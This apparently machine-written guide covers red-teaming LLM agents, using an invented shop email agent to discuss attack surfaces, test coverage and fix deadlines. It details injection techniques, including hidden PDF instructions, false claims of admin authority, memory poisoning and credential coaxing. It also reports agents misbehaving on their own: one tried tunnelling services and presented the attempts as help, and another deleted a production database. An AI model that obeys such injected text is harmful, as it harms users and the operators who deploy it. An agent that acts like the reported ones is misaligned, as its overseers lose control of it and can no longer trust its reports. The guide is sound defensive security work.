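# Red teaming LLM agents: how often to test, what to cover and how fast to fix

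## What an agent testing programme has to decide

Red teaming an LLM agent means attacking it, with its owner's permission, to learn what a real attacker could make it do. An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending an email, paying a refund, running code or changing a record. When a chatbot fails, it produces bad text, but an agent that fails may also have paid someone before anyone reads the text.

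An organisation that tests its agents has to decide how often to test, what to cover, and how soon someone must deal with the failures it finds. These choices depend on one another. A team that tests every week but repairs nothing will know its agents' weaknesses and still be exposed to them. A strict repair deadline also does little good if testers only try the chat window, because they will miss most of the faults.

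### Agents and prompt injection

The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools for discretionary actions. Refunds made through such a tool are discretionary because the model's output determines, case by case, whether the tool runs and for how much, and the programmer does not write a rule for every refund. The notice focuses on systems whose actions make lasting changes outside themselves and leaves ordinary chatbots aside.

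The most important flaw in such systems is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate adds invisible text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Security people call this variant indirect prompt injection, because the candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system and only has to write something it will later process.

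It works because software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched content into a single text, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Nothing inside the model marks which parts are instructions and which are only material to work with. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can fix the underlying flaw there by passing the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs it as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, and he thinks there may never be one.

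He advises assuming that an attacker who can reach the model can use any of its tools, and designing for that. He repeats a rule of thumb from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model that reads email from strangers should therefore have only the tools its owner would give a stranger.

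Public contests give some idea of how often these attacks succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. NIST, whose AI centre helped to analyse the data, describes the targets as a mix of tool-using, coding and computer-using agents, so the 3% is an average over very different systems, as well as over attackers of very different skill. It is also a rate per attempt, and an attacker can easily make many attempts. Gray Swan, which hosted the contest, has continued to run such events, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

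### What red teaming took from soldiers and from penetration testers

The "red" in red teaming comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to the Prussian army of the early nineteenth century, whose officers played a tabletop game with blue pieces for their own side and red for the enemy. In the Cold War exercises that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red team units, and the army taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. Agent testing can easily lose this practice of questioning the plan itself, which for an agent would include asking whether it needs a refund tool at all.

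The working method comes from penetration testing, which NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines as gaining assurance in a system by trying to breach its security, "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The attack is meant to help the defence. NIST's *red team* glossary entry defines the team's job as demonstrating both what a successful attack does and what works for the defenders.

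Penetration testers also agree rules of engagement before they start, which NIST (2008) describes as detailed guidelines and constraints on how the test will run. For an agent, these rules need to name the test accounts, the data testers may touch, the actions they may not take, the conditions under which they stop, and whom they call if they find something urgent. The UK government's guidance page *Penetration testing* adds that if the test will reach a supplier's system, someone must first check that the supplier permits it. This matters for agents because they often depend on connectors that other companies run.

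When people began applying the term to AI, they dropped much of this method. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people prompted eight language models to give bad answers. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objected that such prompting is more like stress testing than an attack on a system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar divide, based on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. The AI teams did not report scanning a system or analysing its vulnerabilities, and no conventional team reported exploiting an AI component.

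Sinha and colleagues argue against separating AI red teaming from cybersecurity, because attackers take the easiest path, whichever department owns it. Some people in the field would keep the two apart, on the ground that AI is different in kind and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on it. For agents, Sinha and colleagues seem clearly right, since the model is new but the refund tool behind it is ordinary software. In a case described on the legal-commentary site Mondaq, testers using only the customer chat window got a consumer assistant to give them full control of its own backend environment, then used it to write an email designed to hijack a second user's agent. A test that checked only for rude answers would have missed all of this, though the testers sell this service and presumably chose a striking example.

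### Why ordinary software testing falls short

An agent may respond differently when a tester sends it the same message again. The model produces a probability for each possible next token, and the surrounding software usually picks among them partly at random, so a small early difference can determine whether the agent issues a refund or politely refuses. Testers can usually reproduce an ordinary bug once they know the steps, but an agent may fail on only some attempts. They therefore need to measure a rate, because a single clean try means very little. Sinha and colleagues ask red teams to plan for this, for instance by randomising tests and varying the conditions.

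An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody has released any code. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* lists the usual causes as a model update, a change in the documents the agent consults, a new tool or an edited system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Suppliers make some of these changes, and others come from staff who would not think of themselves as touching software, such as a customer service employee who rewrites the returns policy. Microsoft treats a single scan as a record of one moment and recommends comparing each new scan with the earlier ones.

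*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience at Perplexity, whose agents serve millions of users. It argues that agents upset core assumptions about the separation of code from data, who has authority over what, and how predictably a program runs. For a tester, this means that any text the agent reads may carry instructions, including text that nobody thinks of as input, such as a delivery note on an order. A filter for known phrases can't catch every such instruction because, as David C points out, an attacker has endless ways to reword it.

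### The example agent

Take an invented agent that answers customer email for an online shop. It reads the message, looks up the order, replies in the shop's name and can pay a refund. Text reaches it through six entry points:

- the text of the customer's message
- attachments to the message
- pages in the shop's knowledge base, such as the returns policy
- free-text fields in order records, such as delivery instructions
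- memory notes, which the agent writes for its own later use
- tool descriptions from an outside connector, meaning the text from another company that explains to the model what each of the connector's tools does

An attacker may want a shop's agent to reveal another customer's data, issue an unauthorised refund, send a message in the shop's name or save a false note to its memory. The agent may read that note weeks later, in a conversation with someone else, and act on it, so the note can do more harm than it first appears to.

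The agent breaks the Willison–Bista rule by design, since it reads mail from strangers and has a tool that pays out money. Plenty of other useful agents would break it too, and their operators would normally be in the same position as the shop, which has accepted a risk it cannot remove and now has to find out how large it is.

The shop's testers have one finding so far. A finding is a recorded failure that a test has shown and that someone must deal with. Here, an instruction hidden in an attachment produced a refund in 6 of 200 attempts. That 3% rate is at least plausible, because it is close to the average in the public contest. How far the shop can rely on it is a separate statistical question.

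### The loop, once through

Followed from start to finish, the attachment finding passes through every stage of a testing programme.

1. List the attack surface. The team writes down everything through which an attacker can influence the agent, and everything the agent can then affect. For the shop these are the six entry points, and the tools and data behind the four goals. The testers on Mondaq found that an agent's real capabilities are often wider than its product team believes, so the team should check the list against the running system.

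2. Test. A tester hides a refund instruction in a PDF, attaches it to an ordinary complaint, and sends it to a test copy of the agent 200 times. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends writing down in advance what would count as success and which alarm ought to go off. Here success means that the refund tool ran. A reply that merely promises a refund would need its own entry.

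3. Record the finding. The record needs the exact attachment, the entry point, the goal, the count of 6 in 200, and the versions of the model, system prompt and tools. Without the versions nobody can later tell whether a repair worked or the model simply changed.

4. Rate it. Three in a hundred sounds low, but any stranger can send the attachment, can send it again, and gets money when it works.

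5. Set a deadline, and name the person who has to meet it.

6. Fix it. The shop could strip hidden text from attachments, require a person to approve refunds, or withdraw the refund tool whenever the agent has opened a stranger's file. Stripping text makes the attack less likely to work without removing the flaw, so it counts as mitigation and not as remediation.

7. Retest. The tester runs the old attack again, along with variations on it. Ten clean attempts would be no comfort: at a 3% rate, the unrepaired agent would pass ten in a row about three times in four. Majumdar and colleagues add that someone must also verify that the fix has not caused new problems, such as an agent that now refuses genuine refunds.

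8. Close the finding. Someone with the authority to do so accepts the evidence, and the attack joins a stored set that the team runs again after every change.

Programmes tend to fail in moving from one of these steps to the next. The common failures AWS lists are testing only at launch, running a generic security assessment with no agent-specific attacks, and not tracking findings until they are fixed. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming without this follow-through performative, which seems fair, since the shop would have paid for 200 attempts and received a report but still had the vulnerability.

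### What a deadline commits anyone to

The agreed deadline in the fifth step for dealing with a finding of a given urgency is usually called a remediation SLA. SLA stands for service-level agreement, a term from contracts in which a supplier promises a measurable standard of service.

An SLA is a policy target inside a company, but it can be enforceable when it is part of a contract with a vendor. If the shop's own engineers have thirty days to deal with the attachment finding and take fifty, the matter may go to a manager or into a quarterly report, but nobody outside the company has a claim. If the shop instead rents the agent from a vendor and the contract sets the thirty days, the shop can enforce the deadline through whatever remedies the contract and the law allow, perhaps a reduced fee, a right to leave, or damages. When outside testers are involved, there may be another timetable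 because, as Sinha and colleagues note, rules of engagement can set expectations for when the owner will mitigate a flaw and when the testers may publish it.

A vendor should be careful about signing a promise to eliminate prompt injection within thirty days. If David C is right that it may never go away entirely, nobody knows how to keep that promise. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording an unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific attack that exploits it as a separate vulnerability, which makes a narrower promise possible. The shop's vendor can then commit to fixing the hidden instruction in the attachment by a set date, while prompt injection as a class stays recorded as a risk that both sides know about.

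## Listing what an attacker can reach

The shop's six entry points and four goals are only a rough description of the attack surface, and the testers need a fuller one before they plan any tests. The product team's architecture diagram is a reasonable place to start, but diagrams tend to show the intended design, which may differ from what was built.

### Taking the inventory

The first entry covers the agent itself. It lists the model, system prompt, tools, memory store and connectors, with a version for each, and names the agent's owner. System prompts often have no version number, but a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that changes whenever anyone edits it, can stand in for one. In *SoK*, a survey of research on agents' attack surface, Dehghantanha (2026) asks for prompt hashes in every test report. If the shop runs a second copy of the agent for another country, with a different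 returns policy, that copy needs its own entry, because an attack that fails on one may work on the other.

Next, the team traces every source of untrusted content. The easiest way is to capture everything the model receives while it handles one email and ask who could have written each passage. Even an order record from the shop's own database contains untrusted text, because the customer typed the delivery instructions.

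Dehghantanha separates a trusted core, whose compromise would undermine the whole system, from everything else. The core consists of the model's weights and system prompt, the software that runs and restricts the tools, the store of passwords and keys, and the index of the company's private documents. User input, external content and tool output are outside it. The shop's knowledge base belongs in the core only while the shop controls who can edit it. If a supplier's product text is added automatically, the supplier can also feed text to the agent.

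It helps to identify who could attack through each source. Dehghantanha lists five kinds of attacker: an outsider who talks to the agent like any other user, someone who controls content the agent will read, someone who tampers with a component, an insider, and someone who has taken over a connected service. For the shop, the outsider writes the customer message, an insider could edit the returns policy, and a dishonest or hacked connector company could change its tool descriptions.

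For each tool, the team writes down what it does, which credential it uses and what that credential permits. Suppose the order lookup logs in with an account that can read every order. The system prompt may tell the agent to look up only the sender's orders, but an attacker who controls the agent can still read them all. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, recommends matching the agent's permissions to those of the user who invokes it. The shop's lookup software would then refuse any order that didn't belong to the sender. It would also need proof of identity beyond the sender's address, which anyone can forge. The inventory should count only limits that software enforces outside the model, such as a maximum refund written into the refund tool's code.

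The entry for memory should record who can cause the agent to save a note, whose conversations will later draw on it, and when it expires. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk by one of the leaders of a widely used list of agent risks, describes an attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini in which planted text was still distorting answers weeks later. In the shop, a note from one customer's conversation can turn up in another's, so memory gives one customer a way to reach another they have never contacted.

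The shop has no other agents, so that line of the inventory reads "none". If somebody connects one, the team would need to know how each agent verifies who sent a message and whether it passes on credentials with a task. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a developer's assistant that leaks a powerful access token to a weaker agent when handing over a task. An attacker can then ask the weaker agent to delete a private code repository.

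Outside components include the connector and less visible things, such as the library that turns a PDF into text. For each one, the team should record who can change it and whether a change can reach the agent without a release by the shop. Tool descriptions are awkward because an agent may reload them while it runs, so the connector company could rewrite them overnight and the agent would pick up the new version.

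If the shop adds a human approval step for refunds, the list should include that step too. The approver will probably read a summary that the agent wrote. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's check of policy requirements, and a finance employee approves a fraudulent payment because the assistant reports that it has verified them. The list should record what the approver sees and how much of it comes from sources other than the agent.

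Finally, the team connects the entries. Dehghantanha draws the system as a graph, with an arrow wherever one part can influence another, and defines the *privilege-escalation distance* as the fewest arrows between any untrusted input and any privileged action:

PED = min dist(u, π)

Here u ranges over the untrusted inputs and π over the privileged actions. In the shop, the route from attachment to model to refund tool has two arrows, so the distance is 2. Adding an approver between the model and the refund tool raises that distance to 3. The agent's overall figure stays at 2 because it is the minimum across all inputs and actions, and the agent can still send a message without approval. It's more useful to calculate the distance for each action separately. The measure also doesn't reflect how good a barrier is, so an approver who approves everything adds as much distance as a careful one.

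### From the inventory to 120 test cells

Six entry points and four goals give 24 pairs. Writing one concrete attack for each pair is a good way to check whether the team understands its agent.

| Entry point | Reveal another customer's data | Unauthorised refund | Message in the shop's name | False note in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Asks for the orders of "my wife's account" | Claims that a manager has agreed to it | Asks for a letter admitting liability | Asks the agent to remember the sender as verified |
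| Attachment | Tells the agent to add recent orders to its reply | Hides a refund instruction in a PDF | Dictates a reply with a harmful link | Supplies new "bank details" to save |
| Knowledge base page | Tells the agent to quote full order records | States that refunds need no order number | Adds a false notice to every reply | Gives a false policy to store |
| Order field | Delivery note asks for a neighbour's order | Delivery note says "lost, refund on contact" | Gift message dictates the reply | Delivery note marks the buyer as trusted |
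| Memory note | Says that two strangers share an account | Says that a refund is overdue | Holds text for use in all replies | Tells the agent to copy the note into new ones |
| Tool description | Demands a full customer record as input | Says to refund before tracking a parcel | Says to notify an outside address | Tells the agent to save the description's instructions |

The same attack can take many forms. The shop's testers sort these into five technique families:

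- open instruction, where the text simply tells the agent what to do
- concealment, such as invisible text, an encoding or another language
- false authority, where the text claims to come from a manager, a developer or the system itself
- gradual steps, where several harmless-looking messages or fragments lead up to the request
- harmful tool input, meaning text that does its damage when the agent passes it to a tool, such as a database command inside an order number

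False authority deserves its own family of attacks because it works so well. NVIDIA's testers often told agents that they were "debugging" or were "admin users", and the agents regularly complied. The testers also gradually coaxed agents into giving up stored credentials, an approach they call "frog-boiling".

Combining five families of attack technique with 24 pairs of entry point and attacker's goal gives 120 test cells. The shop has tested one of them, where it found the refund instruction hidden in an attachment. Its coverage, the share of cells it has tested, is therefore 1 in 120.

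The total depends on how the testers chose their categories. Another team might split concealment into three families and get 168 cells for the same agent, so totals from different companies aren't comparable. Some cells will look far-fetched. For example, an attack that works in gradual steps through a tool description would need the connector company to make several changes in turn. The shop can leave such a cell until last, but it should keep the cell and record the reason for the delay, because deleting it would make the attack surface look smaller than it is.

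### The published lists

Several organisations publish general lists of what can go wrong. The most relevant one for agents comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit known for its top-ten lists of software risks. Its GenAI Security Project published the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* in December 2025, with more than 100 contributors. The tests below are based on Sotiropoulos's explanation of each entry.

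| Entry | What to test |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hide a new goal in an email or document and see whether the agent drops the user's task for it |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Try to make the agent call a permitted tool with harmful inputs or in a harmful order |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Make a request as a low-privilege user and see whether it succeeds with someone else's credentials |
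| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Alter a tool description or a connector's output and see whether the agent obeys it |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Supply text that invites the agent to write or fetch a script, and watch what runs |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Plant a false note in one session and look for its effects in later ones |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forge, alter or replay a message between agents and see whether the receiver accepts it |
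| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Put one false result into a chain of agents and see how far it spreads |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Give approvers a confident but false summary and count how many accept it |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Set a long task with obstacles and compare the agent's account of its work with the logs |

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say in the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that these risks are not theoretical, and they name a real case for six of the ten. They name none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, so the evidence is thinner for the entries about groups of agents. ASI10 fits least well into a table of attackers and entry points because its case apparently involved no attacker. A coding agent on the platform Replit invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted the production database.

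OWASP also keeps an older list for language-model applications in general, and its GenAI Security Project published the *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* in August 2026. According to SC Media, prompt injection still ranks first and leaks of sensitive information rank second. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs, rose from sixth place to third. The rest, in order, are supply-chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, uncontrolled use of computing resources, misinformation, hidden context exposure, flaws in the numerical indexes that a system uses to look up documents, and careless handling of the model's output.

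Earlier editions relied on expert votes alone. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that for 2026 the team collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the team's classifiers to sort. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

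OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare in practice, and the incident data can't show which explanation is right. A shop whose agent pays a refund on a stranger's hidden instruction may also never notice, let alone report it. The public contest's thousands of successful injections are better evidence that the weakness exists than the incident count, which is also weak evidence of how often criminals use it. The shop should keep testing for injection, but the incident data are a good reason to test for other attacks too.

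Both lists are short and fairly abstract. MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is much more detailed. It groups techniques (what attackers do) under tactics (what they are trying to achieve at each stage), a structure borrowed from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Each technique has an identifier, so the shop can label its attachment finding AML.T0051.001 (indirect prompt injection), and an outside tester will know what that means.

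ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 data. By the May 2026 release there were about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, which advises readers to cite the release they used. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a move to monthly releases and a filter for how mature each technique is. A small team may want to use the filter to leave techniques shown only in a laboratory until later.

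New ATLAS entries often come from incidents. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, onto the catalogue and looked for the techniques attackers depended on. This makes ATLAS well grounded, but some attacks will be in use before they are in the catalogue. None of these lists rates how severe a particular finding is, so testers need a scoring system such as OWASP's AIVSS for that.

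### What each kind of list misses

A team that skipped the inventory and tested straight from a published list would miss whatever is peculiar to its own system. For example, no general list mentions the delivery-instructions field in this shop's order records, though any customer can write to it and the agent reads it every time. Testing from a published list would, however, be quick, and other companies would recognise the categories.

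Published lists also have gaps. Dehghantanha compared seven routes of attack with OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications and with ATLAS. The OWASP list had no dedicated category for agent memory or for messages between agents, and ATLAS had no direct equivalent for an attack that spreads from one agent to the next. OWASP's agentic list now covers memory and messages under ASI06 and ASI07, but a team that relied on the 2025 list alone could easily have overlooked the shop's memory notes.

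A list of separate risks also tends to hide attacks that combine several steps. Dehghantanha describes a "cross-tool pivot", in which an attacker uses one tool to set up an attack through another and each step looks harmless. For example, an attacker might use an attachment to get the shop's agent to save a note that a customer is owed money, then claim the money in a polite message the following week. A tester who looked only at the second conversation would see a refund that matched the records. Each of the 120 cells has one entry point and one goal, so the shop also needs some scenarios that run from start to finish. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) uses automated testing to look for vulnerabilities that arise across several tools in a workflow.

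A list built from data flows has the opposite weakness, because it contains only what its makers thought of. The shop chose its four goals by imagining what a thief would want. Dehghantanha's list has seven goals, including resource abuse, which the shop missed. In resource abuse, an attacker gives the agent endless work and runs up its owner's bill. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, describes a tool that writes ordinary-looking requests to make agents consume excessive resources. The paper reports 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 open-source agents tested.

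The shop also forgot that an attacker may want to learn about the agent before attacking it. Hidden context exposure, the eighth entry in the 2026 list, covers leaks of tool definitions, permissions and workflow rules. Drawing on research on more than 170 assistants, Meiri (2026) reports in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that an assistant that refuses to reveal sensitive data may still describe its tools and limits. Meiri's employer, Akamai, is about to sell a detector for such probing, but the observation is easy to check on any assistant.

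Starting from the data flows and then checking the result against the published lists is better than the reverse, which encourages a team to stop once every category has a test. The shop keeps its four goals and 120 cells, and adds two separate checks, one for runaway spending and one for what the agent reveals about itself.

### Ordinary flaws belong on the list

So far most of these attacks work by persuading the model, but many of the worst failures in agents come from conventional security mistakes that the model makes easier to exploit. In July 2026 NVIDIA's red team described four failures that recurred over six months of assessments, mostly of agents that people use through chat.

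The most common weakness was a lack of access control. The testers found agents that held individual users' credentials and would answer any authorised person on the internal network, so one employee could use another's access just by asking. The second weakness was tools that let the agent run arbitrary code. Removing the command line doesn't always prevent this, because an agent that can write files may be able to change a configuration file that another program later executes.

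The third failure was unrestricted outbound network access, which lets an attacker copy data out or open a direct connection into the agent's environment. Where the owner had properly restricted this access, NVIDIA's testers had to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. The fourth failure was leaving passwords and keys in plain text where the agent could access them. Network restrictions did not fully solve this problem, because the testers could often get the agent to print the credentials in the chat.

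Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, looked for "taint-style" vulnerabilities, where text from an untrusted source reaches a sensitive operation, such as running a command, without an adequate check. Their tool, AgentFuzz, automatically generates prompts and steers them towards such operations. It found 34 flaws across 20 open-source agents, and Liu and colleagues report 23 CVE identifiers, the industry's catalogue numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities. Dehghantanha cites an earlier study that found 19 flaws of the most serious kind, remote code execution, across 11 agent frameworks. These figures show that the problem isn't confined to a few careless projects. They don't give a rate for agents in general, because open-source agents are easier to study than commercial ones and may be less carefully built.

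In the assessment on Mondaq, testers combined the two kinds of weakness to get from a chat window to control of the back end. The agent's safety rules were in text files that the account running the agent could edit, so the testers removed the rules. When the environment blocked one route to the outside network, the agent tried several tunnelling services on its own initiative and presented each attempt as help with the user's problem. A conventional attacker would have had to do that work by hand. The underlying faults were in file permissions and network rules, and any penetration tester would recognise them.

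The shop should therefore put a conventional checklist beside its 120 cells. The checklist should cover whether the program that opens attachments can reach the internet, where the payment provider's key is stored and whether the agent can read it, and whether the refund tool itself checks that the order belongs to the person asking. Testers can settle many of these questions by reading the configuration and trying a request or two. That takes much less work than 200 attempts to persuade the agent, and the answer is usually a plain yes or no. It makes sense to do this first, since no prompt can extract a key that the agent can't reach.

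### Where the test has to stop

An inventory covers only the agents that somebody has told the team about. A marketing employee may have connected an assistant to the shop's mailbox months ago with a personal login, and that assistant reads the same hostile mail as the official one. Registers of agents are starting to appear, but Sotiropoulos describes agent identity as an immature field and the commercial registers as proprietary and incomplete. Registers also omit agents that nobody has registered. The team will do better by looking for traces, such as bills from model suppliers, newly issued access keys, and outside applications with permission to read company mail. If it finds an unknown agent, it should identify the owner before attacking it, because nobody has yet agreed on rules of engagement.

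The testers need permission from the connector's supplier before they attack its servers. If the supplier refuses, they can build an imitation of the connector that returns malicious descriptions and results. This tests how the agent reacts to a compromised supplier, but not how easily someone could compromise that supplier. The shop should record the supplier's own security as untested and ask the supplier for its test results.

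The last boundary separates the test from everything it could damage by accident. For the shop, this means the live payment system, real customers' inboxes and the working agent's memory store. The test copy needs a fake payment service, email addresses that the shop controls, a separate memory store and a network rule that blocks every destination the team hasn't listed.

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that misconfigured evaluations of their AI systems had reached real companies. If organisations with that much experience can get the boundary of a test environment wrong, the shop shouldn't assume that its own works just because it appears on a diagram. Before the first attack, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirm that the connection fails. They should repeat the check whenever the environment changes. The network rule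 should be kept where the agent can't edit it.

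## Measuring how much of the attack surface has been tested

Coverage is the share of listed test cells that a team has tested to a stated standard within a stated time. If the shop's testers have now done this for 60 of their 120 cells, their coverage is 50%. The standard is mainly a minimum number of attempts per cell, which we calculate in the next section. The team can change the percentage a great deal by choosing what to count.

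### One set of tests, several percentages

Suppose the 60 tested cells are all the cells for customer messages, attachments and knowledge base pages, so every goal and every technique family has been tried through each. The shop uses its four attacker's goals as its risk categories. It has five tools, counting the outside connector, which no test has called.

| Counted by | Tested | Listed | Coverage |
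|---|---|---|---|
| Risk category | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Technique family | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Tool | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Entry point | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Test cell | 60 | 120 | 50% |

All of these figures are correct, but a manager who hears "100% of risk categories" is unlikely to guess that nobody has tested the order fields, the memory notes or the connector's tool descriptions. The team could even reach 100% by risk category, technique family and entry point while covering only 5% of cells. It would need to test just six cells, one for each entry point, as long as together they included every risk category and technique family.

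The cell is the best denominator for the shop because every attack combines an entry point, a goal and a technique, and an agent that resists one combination may fail on another. The coarser counts still help show where the gaps are.

A tested cell isn't necessarily safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, because red teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs. It adds that results can depend on the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. Two teams could mark the same cell as tested after very different amounts of work, so the record for each cell should include these details.

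### Old tests stop counting

If an employee rewrites the returns policy a week after the tests, the results for the 20 knowledge base cells no longer apply to the agent customers are emailing, so coverage drops to 40/120, or 33%. If the model's supplier then releases an update, coverage drops to zero.

A cell counts as tested only if someone has tested it since the last change that could affect the result. The team should decide in advance which changes affect which cells, since people will be tempted to call an inconvenient change irrelevant. The team should also set a maximum age for every test, because some changes will go unnoticed.

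Teams will dislike a coverage figure that falls to zero whenever a supplier updates a model. They can report the share of cells they have ever tested alongside it, but only the current figure measures how much of the current agent's attack surface has been tested.

### Why attack success rate and coverage disagree

Attack success rate measures how often attacks work. It can be high when testers have found one good trick and used it everywhere.

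Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, built an automated attacker that lets a tester choose between a high success rate and a wide range of attacks. AutoPI uses PIAtlas, the same authors' catalogue of prompt injections, which sorts them by how the attacker constructs the text. The catalogue has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. AutoPI attacks one scenario at a time, meaning a user's task paired with an attacker's goal, and it has three methods:

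- try a fixed opening attack, called the seed
- explore, by having a language model write one short injection for each sub-technique
- exploit, by rewriting a failed injection in the same style, using a judge model's diagnosis of why it failed

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to summarise a web article and send it to a colleague, while the attacker wants the agent to send the colleague a phishing link. The injection worked on the seventh attempt, using a fake error message that said the summary was blocked and told the agent to send the link instead.

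Damianakis and Psounis compared two strategies on about 950 scenarios from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks. Each strategy had up to 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model.

| Strategy | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the seed | 67.0% | 20 of 34 |
| Sweep the catalogue, then rewrite failures | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

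Rewriting the seed broke many more scenarios, but 99% of its successes kept a technique from the seed, and no new technique appeared after the first 100 attempts. The sweep had found 24 working techniques by that point and later found seven more. Another attacker, Climbing the Hill, which was trained by reinforcement learning, broke 84.1% of the scenarios with the same amount of compute. Even in a longer run, only 21 techniques worked for it, and over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. A team that tested only with this attacker would learn mostly about false claims of authority.

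Damianakis and Psounis also call their measure "coverage", but they count techniques that succeeded at least once, whereas the shop counts cells it has tested, whatever the result. An agent that resisted every attack would score zero on their measure. In the sweep against Claude Haiku 5.5, their most robust target, nine techniques succeeded and broke only 6 of 97 scenarios, mostly because the model is stronger.

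The measurement is also somewhat circular, because the same catalogue guides the sweep and scores it. The paper checked for this by comparing equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, the sweep still showed more techniques than seed rewriting (22.9 against 14.9 on average), but its lead over the best rival was small (22.9 against 20.4). So the trade-off between the two strategies looks solid, but AutoPI's superiority over other tools looks less certain.

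The same paper quotes a similar result from ASPIRE, another attack system. ASPIRE had a higher success rate when it only exploited what already worked than when it only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found fewer unique vulnerabilities (24 against 81). Of three defences tested against ASPIRE, PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, yet it removed only 12.5% of the unique vulnerabilities. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

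Leaving a technique out of a test can only make an agent look better. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the agent survives the best attacker who is restricted to class c of techniques. If S is the set of classes tested and C the set of all classes, then:

min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C

The two sides are equal only if the tests include the class of attack the agent is weakest against. An adaptive attacker free to choose any technique may not find that class. In Google's figures, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker. It survived only 36% when the attacker had to use turn injection, which fakes the structure of a conversation.

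### Making breadth part of the search

An automated search can also require breadth from the start. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searches for the set of prompts with the highest total vulnerability score, subject to three constraints. The set can't exceed a maximum size, its prompts must differ from one another by a minimum amount, and it must trigger failures in a minimum share of six threat categories.

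With the coverage, diversity and size constraints all in place, the search found 47 vulnerabilities across all six categories. Without the coverage constraint, it found 44 in only two categories, so the total barely reflected the loss of coverage. Without the diversity constraint, it found 39 in four categories, and the number of novel attack patterns fell from 12 to 6. Removing the size limit raised the total to 52 but cut search efficiency to less than a quarter.

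Wei and colleagues got these figures from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, with supplementary runs on two others, and did not test a deployed agent. The shop can therefore infer little from the exact numbers, but it could easily use the method by giving its automated attacker a minimum budget for each entry point before letting it concentrate on whatever works.

### Auditing an existing test set

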